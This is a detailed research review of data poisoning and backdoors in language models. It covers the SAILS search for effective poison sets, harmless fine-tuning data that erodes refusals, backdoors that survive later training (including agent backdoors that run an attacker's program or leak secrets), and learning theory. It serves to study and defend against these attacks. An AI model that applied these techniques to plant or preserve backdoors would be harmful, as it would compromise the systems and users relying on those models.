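Muhamed and colleagues' search method, SAILS, begins with trial training runs on random sets of poisoned examples. A small language model then learns to predict the result of a run from the text of the examples. Because it evaluates a whole set at once, it can learn that some examples are redundant and others complementary. A prediction takes far less computation than a training run, so the method can rank a very large number of untested sets. It then runs trials on a few of the most promising sets, uses the results to improve the predictor, and repeats.

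The final choice is the set with the best measured result, so the predictor only has to rank one strong set high enough to make the shortlist. Muhamed and colleagues prove that if its predictions are never off by more than $\eta$ in either direction, the chosen set is at most $2\eta$ worse than the best one it ranked. The worst case occurs when the predictor underrates the best set by $\eta$ and overrates every shortlisted set by $\eta$. The guarantee doesn't cover sets that the method never considered.

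The table compares the methods on the small tasks, with prompts that were not used to choose the sets. Every row except the first shows the result for one set chosen after 1,500 trial runs.

| Choice of examples | Refusal | Command | Compliance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average random set | 4% | 39% | 28% | 24% |
| Best of 1,500 random sets | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| Best influence method | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
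| Learned search | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |

More than half of the improvement over an average random set came from trying many sets. Random search raised the average from 24% to 56%, and the learned search added another 21 points. Without any special method, a developer can therefore make a poisoning test much more demanding by repeating it with different examples and keeping the highest result.

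The abstract reports a 30-point lead for the learned search over influence methods, but that compares 1,500 trial runs with only ten. Even the 21-point lead is probably slightly too high, because the table uses the version of the search that worked best on each task. Using a single version for every task gave an average of 72%, which would make the lead about 17 points.

An attacker limited to a few trial runs may do better with influence scores than with the learned search. On SmolLM-360M, TRAK reached 36% with ten runs, too few to train the learned search's predictor. Between about 100 and 1,000 runs, the learned search was the best method tested, reaching 68% after roughly 370, while random search levelled off at about 45%. A reinforcement-learning method reached 74% but needed about 6,500 runs.

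Muhamed and colleagues also tested the search on other models and tasks. On Qwen3-4B, which they poisoned to insert an attacker's command into generated code, the set found by the search reached 67%, compared with 47% for the best random set. For the shopping agent, the increase was smaller, from 84% to 91%. With 100 test requests, a difference that small could be partly due to chance.

The most concerning result is for Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model that the researchers could fine-tune only through an online service. Two poisoned examples among 200 clean ones, chosen through a search of 200 trial runs, produced a 72% success rate. Random pairs averaged 16%, and the best random pair reached 46%. The search did not require the model's weights or gradients, so hiding them would not stop a customer from using this method. A service provider might notice 200 nearly identical training jobs,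 but the study didn't test this.

### Costs and limits of the search

Each trial run took about three minutes in the small tasks, and a complete search took about 76 hours on one high-end graphics processor, at an estimated cost of $75 to $150. In the full tasks, a run took 40 minutes, so 1,500 runs would take 1,000 hours. Muhamed and colleagues avoided most of this computation by training the predictor on the small tasks and making only about ten full-scale runs. The sets they chose had success rates of 80%, 69% and 58%, averaging 69%. Choosing the best of 120 random sets took about as much computation and gave an average of 52%.

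The low poison counts look more impressive than they are because training made many passes through the data. Nine examples repeated over 100 passes expose the model to poison 900 times, close to the 1,000 exposures in Wan and colleagues' attack with 100 examples. Over three passes, the same nine examples would give only 27 exposures. The Llama experiments don't show that choosing examples well could make up for such a large reduction. The Kimi test was closer to normal training, with ten passes and only 20 exposures to poison, but it covered only one behaviour and used a very small clean set of 200 examples.

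How the models were trained also affects how well clean data protects them. The main experiments used full-batch training, in which each weight update averages over the entire dataset. This made the results repeatable, but developers normally update the weights after each small batch. Muhamed and colleagues kept the sets they had already chosen and doubled the clean data. Under full-batch training, the attack's success rate fell to 0% in all three tasks. With batches of 32, the attack remained partly effective, and its success rate reached 71% in one run.

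They attribute the difference to noise from the small batches, but the number of updates could be just as important. With 204 examples, full-batch training makes one update per pass and batches of 32 make seven, so over 50 passes the model gets about 350 updates instead of 50. Small batches also limit how much clean data can dilute the poison. In full-batch training, doubling the clean data roughly halves the poison's share of each update. In a small batch, a poisoned example shares the update with at most 31 others, however large the dataset is. This may be one reason Souly and colleagues, who also used batches of 32, found that adding clean data made so little difference.

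An attacker also may not know which model the developer will train. Muhamed and colleagues tested ten selected sets and ten random ones on nine other models, and compared the best set of each kind by the model's loss on the target response. The selected set had the lower loss on six models for refusal, four for command and six for compliance, or 16 of 27 comparisons. Chance alone would give 13 or 14, and some of the 16 differences were tiny. The search clearly helped with refusal on Llama-3.1-8B, which is closely related to the model the search was designed for. But on Mistral-7B, the best random set for the command task was far stronger than the best selected one.

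An attacker therefore probably needs access to the target model or a closely related one to get most of the benefit. Open models and public fine-tuning services provide that access, but a company that trains a private model on its own data does not. Muhamed and colleagues didn't test their sets against active defences, and their search optimised only for attack success, so some of the chosen examples might be easy to detect.

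They argue that a claim about a pipeline's vulnerability means little without a description of how hard the simulated attacker searched for an effective set of poisoned examples. This seems right, and it applies to many published success rates. A report that an attack "needs 50 examples" usually describes an average over a few random draws. A fair comparison would also require the number of sets tried and the highest success rate among them.

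### Ordinary examples that weaken safety training

The choice of examples can matter even when nobody has altered them. Earlier research found that fine-tuning a chatbot on harmless data can make it more willing to answer harmful requests. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, Luxi He, Xia and Henderson (2024) asked whether some harmless examples are especially likely to have this effect.

The researchers started with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refused essentially all of the 520 harmful test requests. They took training examples from Alpaca and Dolly, two public instruction datasets, and used a keyword filter to remove openly harmful examples and those meant to teach safety. They then used the model's internal features to find the remaining examples most similar to a small set of harmful ones.

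They measured resemblance in two ways. Representation matching compares the numbers inside the model after it has read each example, and selects the harmless examples closest to the harmful ones. Gradient matching compares how the examples would change the weights. If $g(z)$ is the gradient for a harmless example $z$, its score is

$$\text{score}(z)=g(z)\cdot g_{\text{harm}}-g(z)\cdot g_{\text{safe}}$$

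where $g_{\text{harm}}$ is the average gradient for ten harmful requests with harmful answers, and $g_{\text{safe}}$ is the average for the same requests with safe answers. A high score means that training on the example should push the model towards answering such requests and away from refusing them.

For each method, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the 100 highest-ranked examples for five passes and repeated the training five times. The table shows the average share of harmful requests that received an answer GPT-3.5 judged fully harmful.

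| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 chosen by representation | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 chosen by gradient | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave a rate of 65.8%, so the selected Alpaca examples did about as much damage. They also weakened the safety of other models. On Llama-3-8B, the rate was 25.9% after training on random data and 57.0% after training on the examples chosen by representation, even though Luxi He and colleagues had selected those examples using the older model. The effect was smaller on Gemma-7B, where the rate rose from 34.2% to 49.3%.

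The gradient score needed its second term, the comparison with safe answers, to rank examples correctly. When the researchers measured only similarity to the harmful examples, models trained on the lowest-ranked Alpaca examples gave harmful answers slightly more often than models trained on the highest-ranked, at 53.1% compared with 46.6%. After the researchers added the second term, the rate for the lowest-ranked examples was only 3.8%. As with TRAK, a score that seems reasonable can rank examples badly, and the researchers discovered the problem only by training on both ends of the ranking.

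Many of the selected examples were lists or maths problems, such as tips for staying motivated or simple unit conversions. To test whether the format mattered, Luxi He and colleagues rewrote the answers in random Alpaca examples as lists. Fine-tuning on the rewritten examples raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 13.0% to 55.5%. The researchers conjecture that safety training works largely by making the model begin its answer with a refusal, and that training on many answers that begin with the first item of a list could weaken this tendency.

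Many of the selected examples are alike, whereas Muhamed and colleagues found that varied sets usually worked better. The two results don't necessarily conflict. A set of 100 examples has more room for repetition than a set of four, and a model may need less variety to stop refusing than to learn a new response to a trigger. Luxi He and colleagues scored each example separately rather than searching for the most damaging combination, so their results may understate the worst case.

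The fine-tuned model answers harmful requests without any trigger, so this effect is not a backdoor. It isn't necessarily an attack either, since a developer could cause it by accident while using unaltered examples to improve a model's arithmetic. When Luxi He and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 100 random problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions, it gave harmful answers 41.0% of the time.

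Someone could still exploit the effect by publishing a dataset of selected harmless examples. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) explores that possibility and treats the most damaging examples as outliers from what a safety-trained model normally handles. But in Luxi He and colleagues' experiments, the selected examples made up the entire training set, so the results don't show how few would be enough in a larger mixture. Training on all of Alpaca, which includes the same examples, did less damage, but that run also made only one pass through the data and used larger batches.

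Developers can use the same scores to choose safer data if they check what the scores measure. Luxi He and colleagues found that raw gradients favoured short examples, and they corrected for this. The later paper also reports a strong length bias in the outlier score it started from. Without a correction, a developer could end up sorting the data partly by length.

In the maths experiment, fine-tuning on the 100 problems with the highest gradient scores led to harmful answers 53.4% of the time, compared with 19.4% for the 100 with the lowest. Accuracy on new maths problems was similar, at 21.0% and 19.2%. A developer could therefore avoid much of the damage and lose little accuracy by using the lowest-scoring problems, although neither set improved much on the original model's 18.4%. Harmfulness results for the lowest-scoring problems varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation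 of 16 points, so the developer would still need to test the finished model's safety.

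## Experiments that follow a backdoor through later training

Most of the experiments so far tested a model right after it was trained on poisoned data. Developers usually train a model further before releasing it, so an attack's efficiency also depends on whether the backdoor survives that training. If it doesn't, the attacker gains nothing, however few poisoned examples the attack needed.

Poison can enter during pretraining, instruction tuning, preference training or reinforcement learning, and every later stage may weaken it. Clean data seldom contains the secret trigger, so it doesn't directly teach the model to ignore it. Clean data can still affect the backdoor because ordinary behaviour and the backdoor depend on the same weights. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) analyse this effect by taking the product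 of the gradients from backdoor and clean examples, the same product used in influence scores. If the clean examples push the weights away from the backdoor, the product is negative and a training step weakens the backdoor. If the two kinds of example change the weights in unrelated ways, the product is close to zero and the step leaves the backdoor largely intact.

Later training stages can affect a backdoor in different ways. Instruction tuning teaches the model to hold a conversation, so the effects of a backdoor planted in pretraining may first appear after this stage. Preference training makes rejected answers less likely, so it works against backdoors that produce harmful answers. Reinforcement learning scores only what the model generates during training, so if none of the prompts contains the trigger, the backdoored behavior will rarely occur and be penalized.

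### Early results on safety training

The best-known result comes from *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained backdoors into models and then tried to remove them with safety training. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the safety training mostly failed to remove them, and lists the study among those suggesting that larger models are more susceptible. Hubinger and colleagues installed their backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, so their result shows that a well-learned backdoor can persist, but not that one learned from a handful of poisoned examples would.

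Zhang and colleagues tested a weaker attacker, who could only add text to the pretraining data. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then applied clean instruction tuning and DPO. The poisoned documents imitated conversations in the formats of five existing chatbots, none of which matched the format the developer later used. The researchers counted an attack as persistent if the finished model still differed measurably from an unpoisoned one.

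Three of the four target behaviours persisted. The strongest backdoor made the model produce gibberish and still worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts after both stages. A second backdoor made the model repeat its own prompt, which could reveal confidential instructions. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, it leaked more text than a handwritten extraction attack did on clean models. The third attack used no trigger and made the models favour certain products and false claims, such as California being larger than Texas.

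The fourth behaviour, answering harmful requests, did not persist because the models had never learned to give coherent harmful answers, not because safety training removed it. When the trigger was present, they often produced repetitive nonsense. Someone who tested only the finished models could easily have mistaken this failure to learn for successful removal.

The gibberish backdoor also persisted at a poison rate of 0.001%, or about a million tokens. At 0.01%, it worked about as well as at 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the other behaviours below 0.1%, so the 0.001% result applies only to gibberish.

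They argued that an attacker could poison 0.1% of the training data, because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the corpus they sampled from and edits timed to its snapshots could poison about 0.27% of that corpus. The argument is weaker for the newer Dolma 3, where Wikipedia's share is far smaller.

### Poison in preference data

An attacker who poisons preference data has less control over what the model learns. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied a dishonest annotator who writes harmful requests containing a trigger and marks the more harmful of two answers as better. These comparisons train the reward model, but the annotator can't write or score the answers that the language model gives during reinforcement learning.

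The researchers simulated the attack on about 42,500 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, using Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The reward model was easy to corrupt. Without poison, the 7-billion-parameter version preferred the safer answer 73% of the time. When the trigger was present, that rate fell to 42.5% with 0.5% of the comparisons poisoned (212 examples) and to 28.2% with 5% poisoned. Accuracy without the trigger stayed at about 74%, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

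The final language model was much harder to corrupt than the reward model. The backdoor appeared only when at least 5% of the comparisons (more than 2,100 examples) were poisoned, ten times the amount that corrupted the reward model. A likely reason is that the language model must first produce a harmful answer by chance before the reward model can reinforce it. Poisoning 3% was enough when all the poisoned examples concerned one topic, but the backdoor then generalized poorly to other topics.

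The attack also worked at a 3% poison rate after two passes of reinforcement learning, though less well than after one pass at 5%. Rando and Tramèr take this as a sign that the poison rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees. Two passes at 3% show the model slightly more poisoned prompts, counting repeats, than one pass at 5%, but a single comparison is weak evidence.

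Poisoned comparisons affect the language model more directly in DPO because it trains the model on the comparisons themselves. In their benchmark PoisonBench, Fu and colleagues used DPO with poison rates of 3% for inserting a name into answers and 5% for making answers worse. For the second attack, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in about 3,100 comparisons. The trigger then lowered helpfulness scores by 21 to 58 points across 22 models, but honesty scores by no more than 12.

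They also varied the poison rate $r$ from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the name's frequency rose roughly in a straight line with $r$. For mentions of a carmaker by Llama-3-8B, the fit was

$$\ln f = 143.37\,r-7.41$$

In Fu and colleagues' formula, each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the number of mentions by about 4.2. A rate of 0.1% multiplies it by only 1.15, from roughly 0.06% of answers to 0.07%. This suggests that small amounts of poison have little effect, contrary to their conclusion that even a minimal amount can substantially change a model's behaviour.

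However, the formula describes an attack triggered by a short question that people might ask anyway. At a poison rate of 3%, this trigger raised Llama-3-8B's mentions of the carmaker by 5.6 percentage points, while an unusual word raised them by 96.6 points. Preference poisoning may therefore need far fewer examples than the formula implies when the trigger is distinctive.

Poisoning the instruction data was even more effective. With the ordinary trigger, mentions of the four targets rose by an average of 3.6 points in Phi-2 when the preference data was poisoned, and by 86.4 points when the instruction data was poisoned. For Llama-3-8B, the increases were 42.5 and 95.3 points. This comparison shows how readily a model learns from poison at each stage. It doesn't show how long the effect lasts, because the paper doesn't report whether clean preference training followed the poisoned instruction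 tuning.

### Poisoning instruction and preference data together

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and three Qwen3 models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 4,500 harmful requests paired with refusals. They poisoned some of the refusal examples by adding a trigger phrase and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples (90 examples, or about 0.4% of the whole instruction set) gave an attack success rate above 90%.

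Clean preference training then reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero in all four models, whether the researchers used DPO or reinforcement learning with a reward model. An attacker who could poison only the instruction data would have failed, despite needing very few examples to install the backdoor.

Poisoning the preference data with the same trigger changed the result. The table gives success rates for Qwen3-1.7B after DPO. Sanderson and colleagues report their poisoning budgets as percentages of two different datasets. The approximate counts assume that they used the whole preference set of about 42,500 comparisons, as Rando and Tramèr did.

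| Refusal examples poisoned | Comparisons poisoned | Poisoned examples in total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | Up to 180 | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 640 | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 850 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 450 | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 300 | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues describe splitting the poison between the two stages as a better use of a fixed 1.5% budget. Adding the percentages makes little sense because the two datasets differ in size, so 0.5% is about 22 refusal examples but about 210 comparisons. The split looks even better when measured in examples, since about 22 poisoned refusals and 425 poisoned comparisons had a slightly larger effect than 640 poisoned comparisons alone.

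The contrast was sharper in reinforcement learning. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's comparisons had almost no effect by itself, and neither did poisoning the instruction data, but doing both worked on the larger models. The combined attack failed on Qwen3-1.7B even with 10% of the comparisons poisoned. In the earlier study, Rando and Tramèr had also poisoned the instruction-tuning data, for simplicity, and they state that their attack works without it. The newer experiments suggest that it could have helped considerably, though they used different models and settings.

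The two-stage experiments by Sanderson and colleagues don't establish their claim that clean preference training only deactivates the backdoor instead of eliminating it. The preference data was poisoned from the start, so it could have preserved the backdoor before clean examples weakened it. A better test is to apply clean training first and then try to bring the backdoor back. They did something close to this in a three-stage experiment, where poisoned instruction tuning was followed by clean DPO and then by reinforcement learning with a poisoned reward model. The backdoor did not return. However, a backdoor from the DPO stage did last into reinforcement learning when the reward model was also poisoned.

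The combined attack also seems to require coordination. In the DPO experiments, when separate attackers used different triggers at the two stages, the earlier trigger had only a small effect, far smaller than the later one's. Two attackers who don't know about each other would probably gain little from each other's poisoning, and the main risk comes from one attacker who can reach both datasets.

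### A pretraining backdoor followed through four stages

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tracks a more dangerous behaviour over a longer sequence of training. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to train each into an agent that writes computer commands.

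They tried two triggers. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could occur naturally on that company's computers. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model at a poison rate of 0.1%, averaged over three training runs.

| Trigger and measure | Pretraining | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
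|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, at least one success in 32 attempts | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| File path, single attempts | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, at least one success in 32 attempts | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Rare string, single attempts | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

Clean instruction tuning made the backdoor far more visible. According to the researchers, a pretrained model hasn't yet learned the format of the agent's conversations, so it can't act on what it has learned about the trigger. A developer who tested the model only before instruction tuning could have missed the backdoor. At that stage, in one of the three runs with the file-path trigger, only 1.3% of prompts produced the command in any of 32 attempts.

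DPO and reinforcement learning then had little effect, but both stages were fairly light. DPO made three passes over 9,369 safety comparisons, or about 220 weight updates, and reinforcement learning used 200 tasks. The DPO runs by Sanderson and colleagues used a learning rate five times higher and would have made about 2,700 updates if they covered the whole preference set. The safety comparisons also had little to do with computer commands, so they provided little training against this behaviour.

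The backdoor's success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were written. Some were sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command, much like those Zhang and colleagues used. Others stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary technical prose. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the file-path backdoor's success rate was 92.7% with statements and 3.2% with conversations, counting any success in 32 attempts. The researchers suggest, but did not directly test, that clean conversations can overwrite a learned response pattern more easily than a learned fact.

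Larger models were more vulnerable at this poison rate. With the file-path trigger, the final rate for 32 attempts rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. The middle model's three runs ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, so its average is a rough estimate.

Much less of the backdoor remained at lower poison rates. The researchers tested these rates once each, using the rare-string trigger on the 4-billion-parameter model. The first three result columns show how often at least one of 32 attempts succeeded.

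| Poison rate | Poisoned documents | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Single attempts at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 500,000 | 22.5% | 24.2% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The paper emphasises that the backdoor never disappeared completely, and the success rate on the same tasks without the trigger was indeed 0%. But a single-attempt success rate of 0.07% is about one success in 1,400 tries, which would matter only to an attacker who could expose the agent to the trigger very often. The slightly higher result at the lowest poison rate is probably due to chance.

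In five smaller tests with 250 poisoned documents, the finished agents never produced the command. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to make models produce gibberish straight after pretraining, but that result doesn't carry over to this behaviour.

The same tests raise doubts about whether a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the rare-string trigger worked on 20.8% of prompts in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 40 billion tokens, and on 0.8% in the larger model, which was trained on 100 billion. The extra clean data may have diluted the poison, but repeated runs vary so much that two single runs can't confirm this.

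### Backdoors in models that other developers adapt

Many developers start from a model that someone else trained. Zhan and colleagues (a different group from Zhang and colleagues) give the example of Composer 2, a coding model that Cursor built on the openly available Kimi K2.5. When an attacker publishes a model for others to build on, the relevant measure of efficiency is how much effort it takes to make the backdoor survive their training.

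Zhan and colleagues gave three Qwen coding models a backdoor that made them send a file of passwords and other secrets to an attacker. They then trained the models further, as an unsuspecting developer would, with 3,000 updates of clean instruction tuning on software tasks and 150 steps of reinforcement learning. The attacker had no access to the developer's data.

| Model | Before clean training | After instruction tuning | After reinforcement learning |
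|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Instruction tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the remainder almost unchanged. In a second test, with the trigger near the start of the task, the rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each rate comes from 100 prompts, so the increase could be due to chance.

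The largest model is a poor example of a hidden backdoor because the attack cut the share of problems it solved on SWE-bench Lite, a test of software repair, from 33.7% to 6.7%. A developer who ran this common benchmark before adopting the model would have seen that something was wrong.

An attacker can also prepare a backdoor to survive later training. Zhan and colleagues trained the poisoned models further before release, to strengthen the backdoor and reduce its conflict with ordinary software tasks. This raised the final success rate in the 7-billion-parameter model from 20% to 76%. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) takes a similar approach and reports over 99% persistence through several rounds of clean fine-tuning on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. Results for ordinary backdoors may therefore understate what an attacker who plans for persistence can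 achieve.

Clean training on an unrelated task can also leave much of a backdoor in place. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a model that revealed its hidden instructions when an input reached a certain length. After the researchers trained it to sort news articles by subject, the attack's success rate fell to about 40%. The model sorted 91.6% of articles correctly, compared with 91.7% for a model without a backdoor.

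*Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different result for Google's Gemini Nano, a model with 1.8 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on 1,000 coding examples, 200 of which were copies of one poisoned example. A specific coding question then made the model write a program containing the attacker's secret key. With enough trainable LoRA weights, it reproduced a 100-character key perfectly. After further training on clean coding examples, it reproduced none of the key, even though the clean data did not contain the trigger question.

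Lin and colleagues suggest two reasons why their result differs from that of Hubinger and colleagues. Their backdoor was unlike anything in the clean data, whereas the earlier backdoors were closer to the data used for safety training. They also used a stricter definition of success, which required an exact key. The second reason is more convincing, because a model that still wrote insecure programs, but with a different key, would count as cured. The first is weaker because the trigger was an ordinary coding question, so the clean data contained many similar questions with normal answers. By the reasoning of Zhan and colleagues, that similarity would make clean training work against the backdoor.

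### Why some backdoors survive

The stage at which poison enters only partly explains why some backdoors survive. Poison from pretraining has to survive more training than poison from instruction tuning, yet the gibberish and file-path backdoors lasted through all of it. Those attacks used far more poison, about 100 million tokens at a rate of 0.1%, while Sanderson and colleagues installed their backdoor with about 90 examples. Zhan and colleagues found that stronger backdoors survived instruction tuning better, so the amount of poison could matter more than the stage. None of these studies compared how well a backdoor survives when the same amount of poison for the same behaviour is added during pretraining rather than instruction tuning.

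The target behaviour affects whether a backdoor survives, because later training opposes some behaviours and not others. Clean preference data on safety contains many harmful requests and favours the safer answers, so it trains against a backdoor that answers harmful requests, even if the trigger never appears. The same data does not train a model against producing gibberish or running a command after seeing a file path. That fits the results after DPO, where the harmful-answer backdoor vanished and the other two survived. The backdoors of Hubinger and colleagues are harder to fit into this pattern, though the large amount of malicious training data may have made them unusually strong.

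More clean training usually weakens a backdoor, but not always steadily. Souly and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning after the poison weakened their backdoor. In the 7-billion-parameter coding model, the success rate rose and fell during instruction tuning, and further training on the same clean data reduced it without eliminating it. A single test partway through training could therefore mislead researchers about whether the backdoor is disappearing.

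Yan and colleagues found with their topic attack that clean examples containing the trigger can weaken a backdoor. Later training may weaken backdoors with natural triggers in the same way. A company that trains an agent on its own software tasks would probably include many file paths containing its name, each followed by harmless commands. The agents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* learned from public datasets instead, so the 92.7% result may overstate the danger to such a company.

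## What has been proved about backdoors

Experiments test only the attacks and defences that researchers try, while a theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions, including attacks nobody has invented yet. But the models in these theorems are much simpler than language models, and most are classifiers that sort inputs into two groups.

### Spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, asked when a backdoor is possible. Their learner searches a fixed class of classifiers, $\mathcal{H}$, for one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. One classifier in the class, $h^*$, labels every input correctly. The attacker takes random examples from one group, adds a trigger that doesn't change their true label, and gives them the other group's label. The attack succeeds if the trained classifier also gives that wrong label to new inputs with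 the trigger and stays accurate on normal ones.

Whether this can happen depends on the "memorization capacity", which is the number of extra labels the class can fit without changing its answers on normal data. Formally, it is the largest $k$ for which there are separate sets of inputs $X_1,\dots,X_k$ such that, for every choice of labels $b_1,\dots,b_k$, some classifier $\hat h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

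$$\hat h(x)=b_i\ \text{ for all } x\in X_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\hat h(x)=h^*(x)\big]=1$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of normal inputs. The second condition is strict. The classifier may differ from the correct one only on inputs that have zero probability in normal data, so it isn't enough for them to be rare.

The simplest example is a linear classifier with an input feature that normal data never uses. Suppose each input consists of two numbers. The first, $x_1$, lies between −5 and 5, and its sign is the correct label. The second, $x_2$, is always 0 in normal data, and the trigger sets it to 1. Consider the classifier

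$$\hat h(x)=\operatorname{sign}(x_1-10\,x_2)$$

On normal inputs the second term is zero, so the classifier is always right. With the trigger, even the largest positive input gives $5-10=-5$, so every triggered input gets a negative label. Changing the minus sign to a plus would give every triggered input a positive label. The class can therefore fit either label on triggered inputs, and its capacity is at least 1. The general proof, in the appendix to *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, also gives an unused feature enough weight to outweigh everything else.

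If normal data filled the whole space, $x_2$ would take many values, and any change to the dividing line would mislabel some normal inputs. The capacity would then be zero. Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor is impossible when the capacity for triggered inputs is zero and possible when it is at least 1. In the second case, the attacker needs a number of poisoned examples of the order of

$$m\approx\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

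Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the whole attack fails. The VC dimension, $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})$, measures how flexible the class is, and equals the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way.

The number of clean examples doesn't appear in the formula, so the number of poisoned examples an attack needs stays constant as the clean data grows. This was proved four years before Souly and colleagues measured a constant count in language models. The result follows largely from the assumption that the learner fits every training example whenever some classifier can. Such a learner can't ignore a few poisoned examples, however many clean ones there are.

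The theorem suggests why language models might be vulnerable. They have many weights, and an invented phrase that never occurs in normal text resembles the unused feature. A popular topic does not resemble it, which fits the weaker results that Yan and colleagues got after adding clean examples about Joe Biden.

But the theorem doesn't prove anything about language models, which produce text and usually don't fit every training example. Manoj and Blum also note that arguments based on VC dimension can't explain why neural networks work well on new data. If the VC dimension of an 8-billion-parameter model were equal to its number of parameters, the formula would give about 40 billion poisoned examples for an 80% success rate, ignoring constant factors. In fine-tuning experiments, about 30 were enough. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only gives a sufficient number, but it means the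 formula isn't useful for predicting how many poisoned examples an attack needs.

Manoj and Blum also prove a result that favours the defender. A defender who knows every possible trigger can look for a classifier that stays correct when any of them is present. If the search succeeds, the backdoor has failed, but if the error on the training data stays high, the data is probably poisoned. This works in theory for small changes to an image, but a trigger in text could be any phrase, style or topic, so nobody can list them all.

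### Theories of the constant count

More recent theory tries to explain how an attack can succeed when poison is a tiny share of the data. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that one poisoned example can be enough. The attacker doesn't need to see the clean data, but must know its size, the training method and a limit on how large the inputs can be. For a linear classifier, the poisoned example needs a length of

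$$r>\tfrac12\left(n\tau R+\sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2+\tfrac{4}{C}}\right)$$

The $n$ clean examples each have length at most $R$, and $\tau$ is an upper limit on how closely any of them aligns with the poisoned example. $C$ sets how heavily training penalises mistakes. Together, the clean examples can counteract the poison by at most $n\tau R$, so the poisoned example's length $r$ must grow roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. If the clean examples have no component in the poison's direction, $\tau$ is zero and the condition becomes $r>1/\sqrt{C}$, which doesn't depend on the size of the dataset.

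Peinemann and colleagues prove a similar result for some neural networks, under further assumptions about the networks' width and how far training moves the weights. But an attacker who writes text has no obvious way to make one document a million times stronger, and the researchers didn't study whether a filter would notice such an extreme example.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, set out to explain the constant count directly. They analyse a single artificial neuron,

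$$f(x)=w\cdot x+\frac{\beta}{2}(u\cdot x)^2+c$$

trained on two bell-shaped clusters of data. The attacker shifts a share $\pi$ of one cluster by a trigger of strength $\alpha$ and changes its labels. Without the squared term, the poison tilts the weights by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. A triggered input is itself shifted by $\alpha$, so the total effect is proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. With the squared term, the neuron can learn to detect the trigger. The poison makes $\beta$ proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$, and squaring the triggered input contributes another $\alpha^2$, for a total of $\pi\alpha^4$.

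A model that learns features can therefore pick up a strong trigger from much less poison. In tests on images of handwritten digits, with 1% of one class poisoned, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the squared term and 15% without it. At a fixed trigger strength, the effect still shrinks as clean data dilutes the poison. The formula therefore doesn't imply a constant count, although Seddik and Seddik describe the effect as a mechanism for it. They also assume unlimited data, so their analysis considers only the poison's share, and they leave training on a finite dataset to future work.

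Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, study linear models at a fixed poison rate, $\phi$. They vary the strength of the trigger in training but keep it the same at test time. The effect of the attack follows

$$h(\alpha)\approx\frac{A\alpha}{B+C\alpha^2}$$

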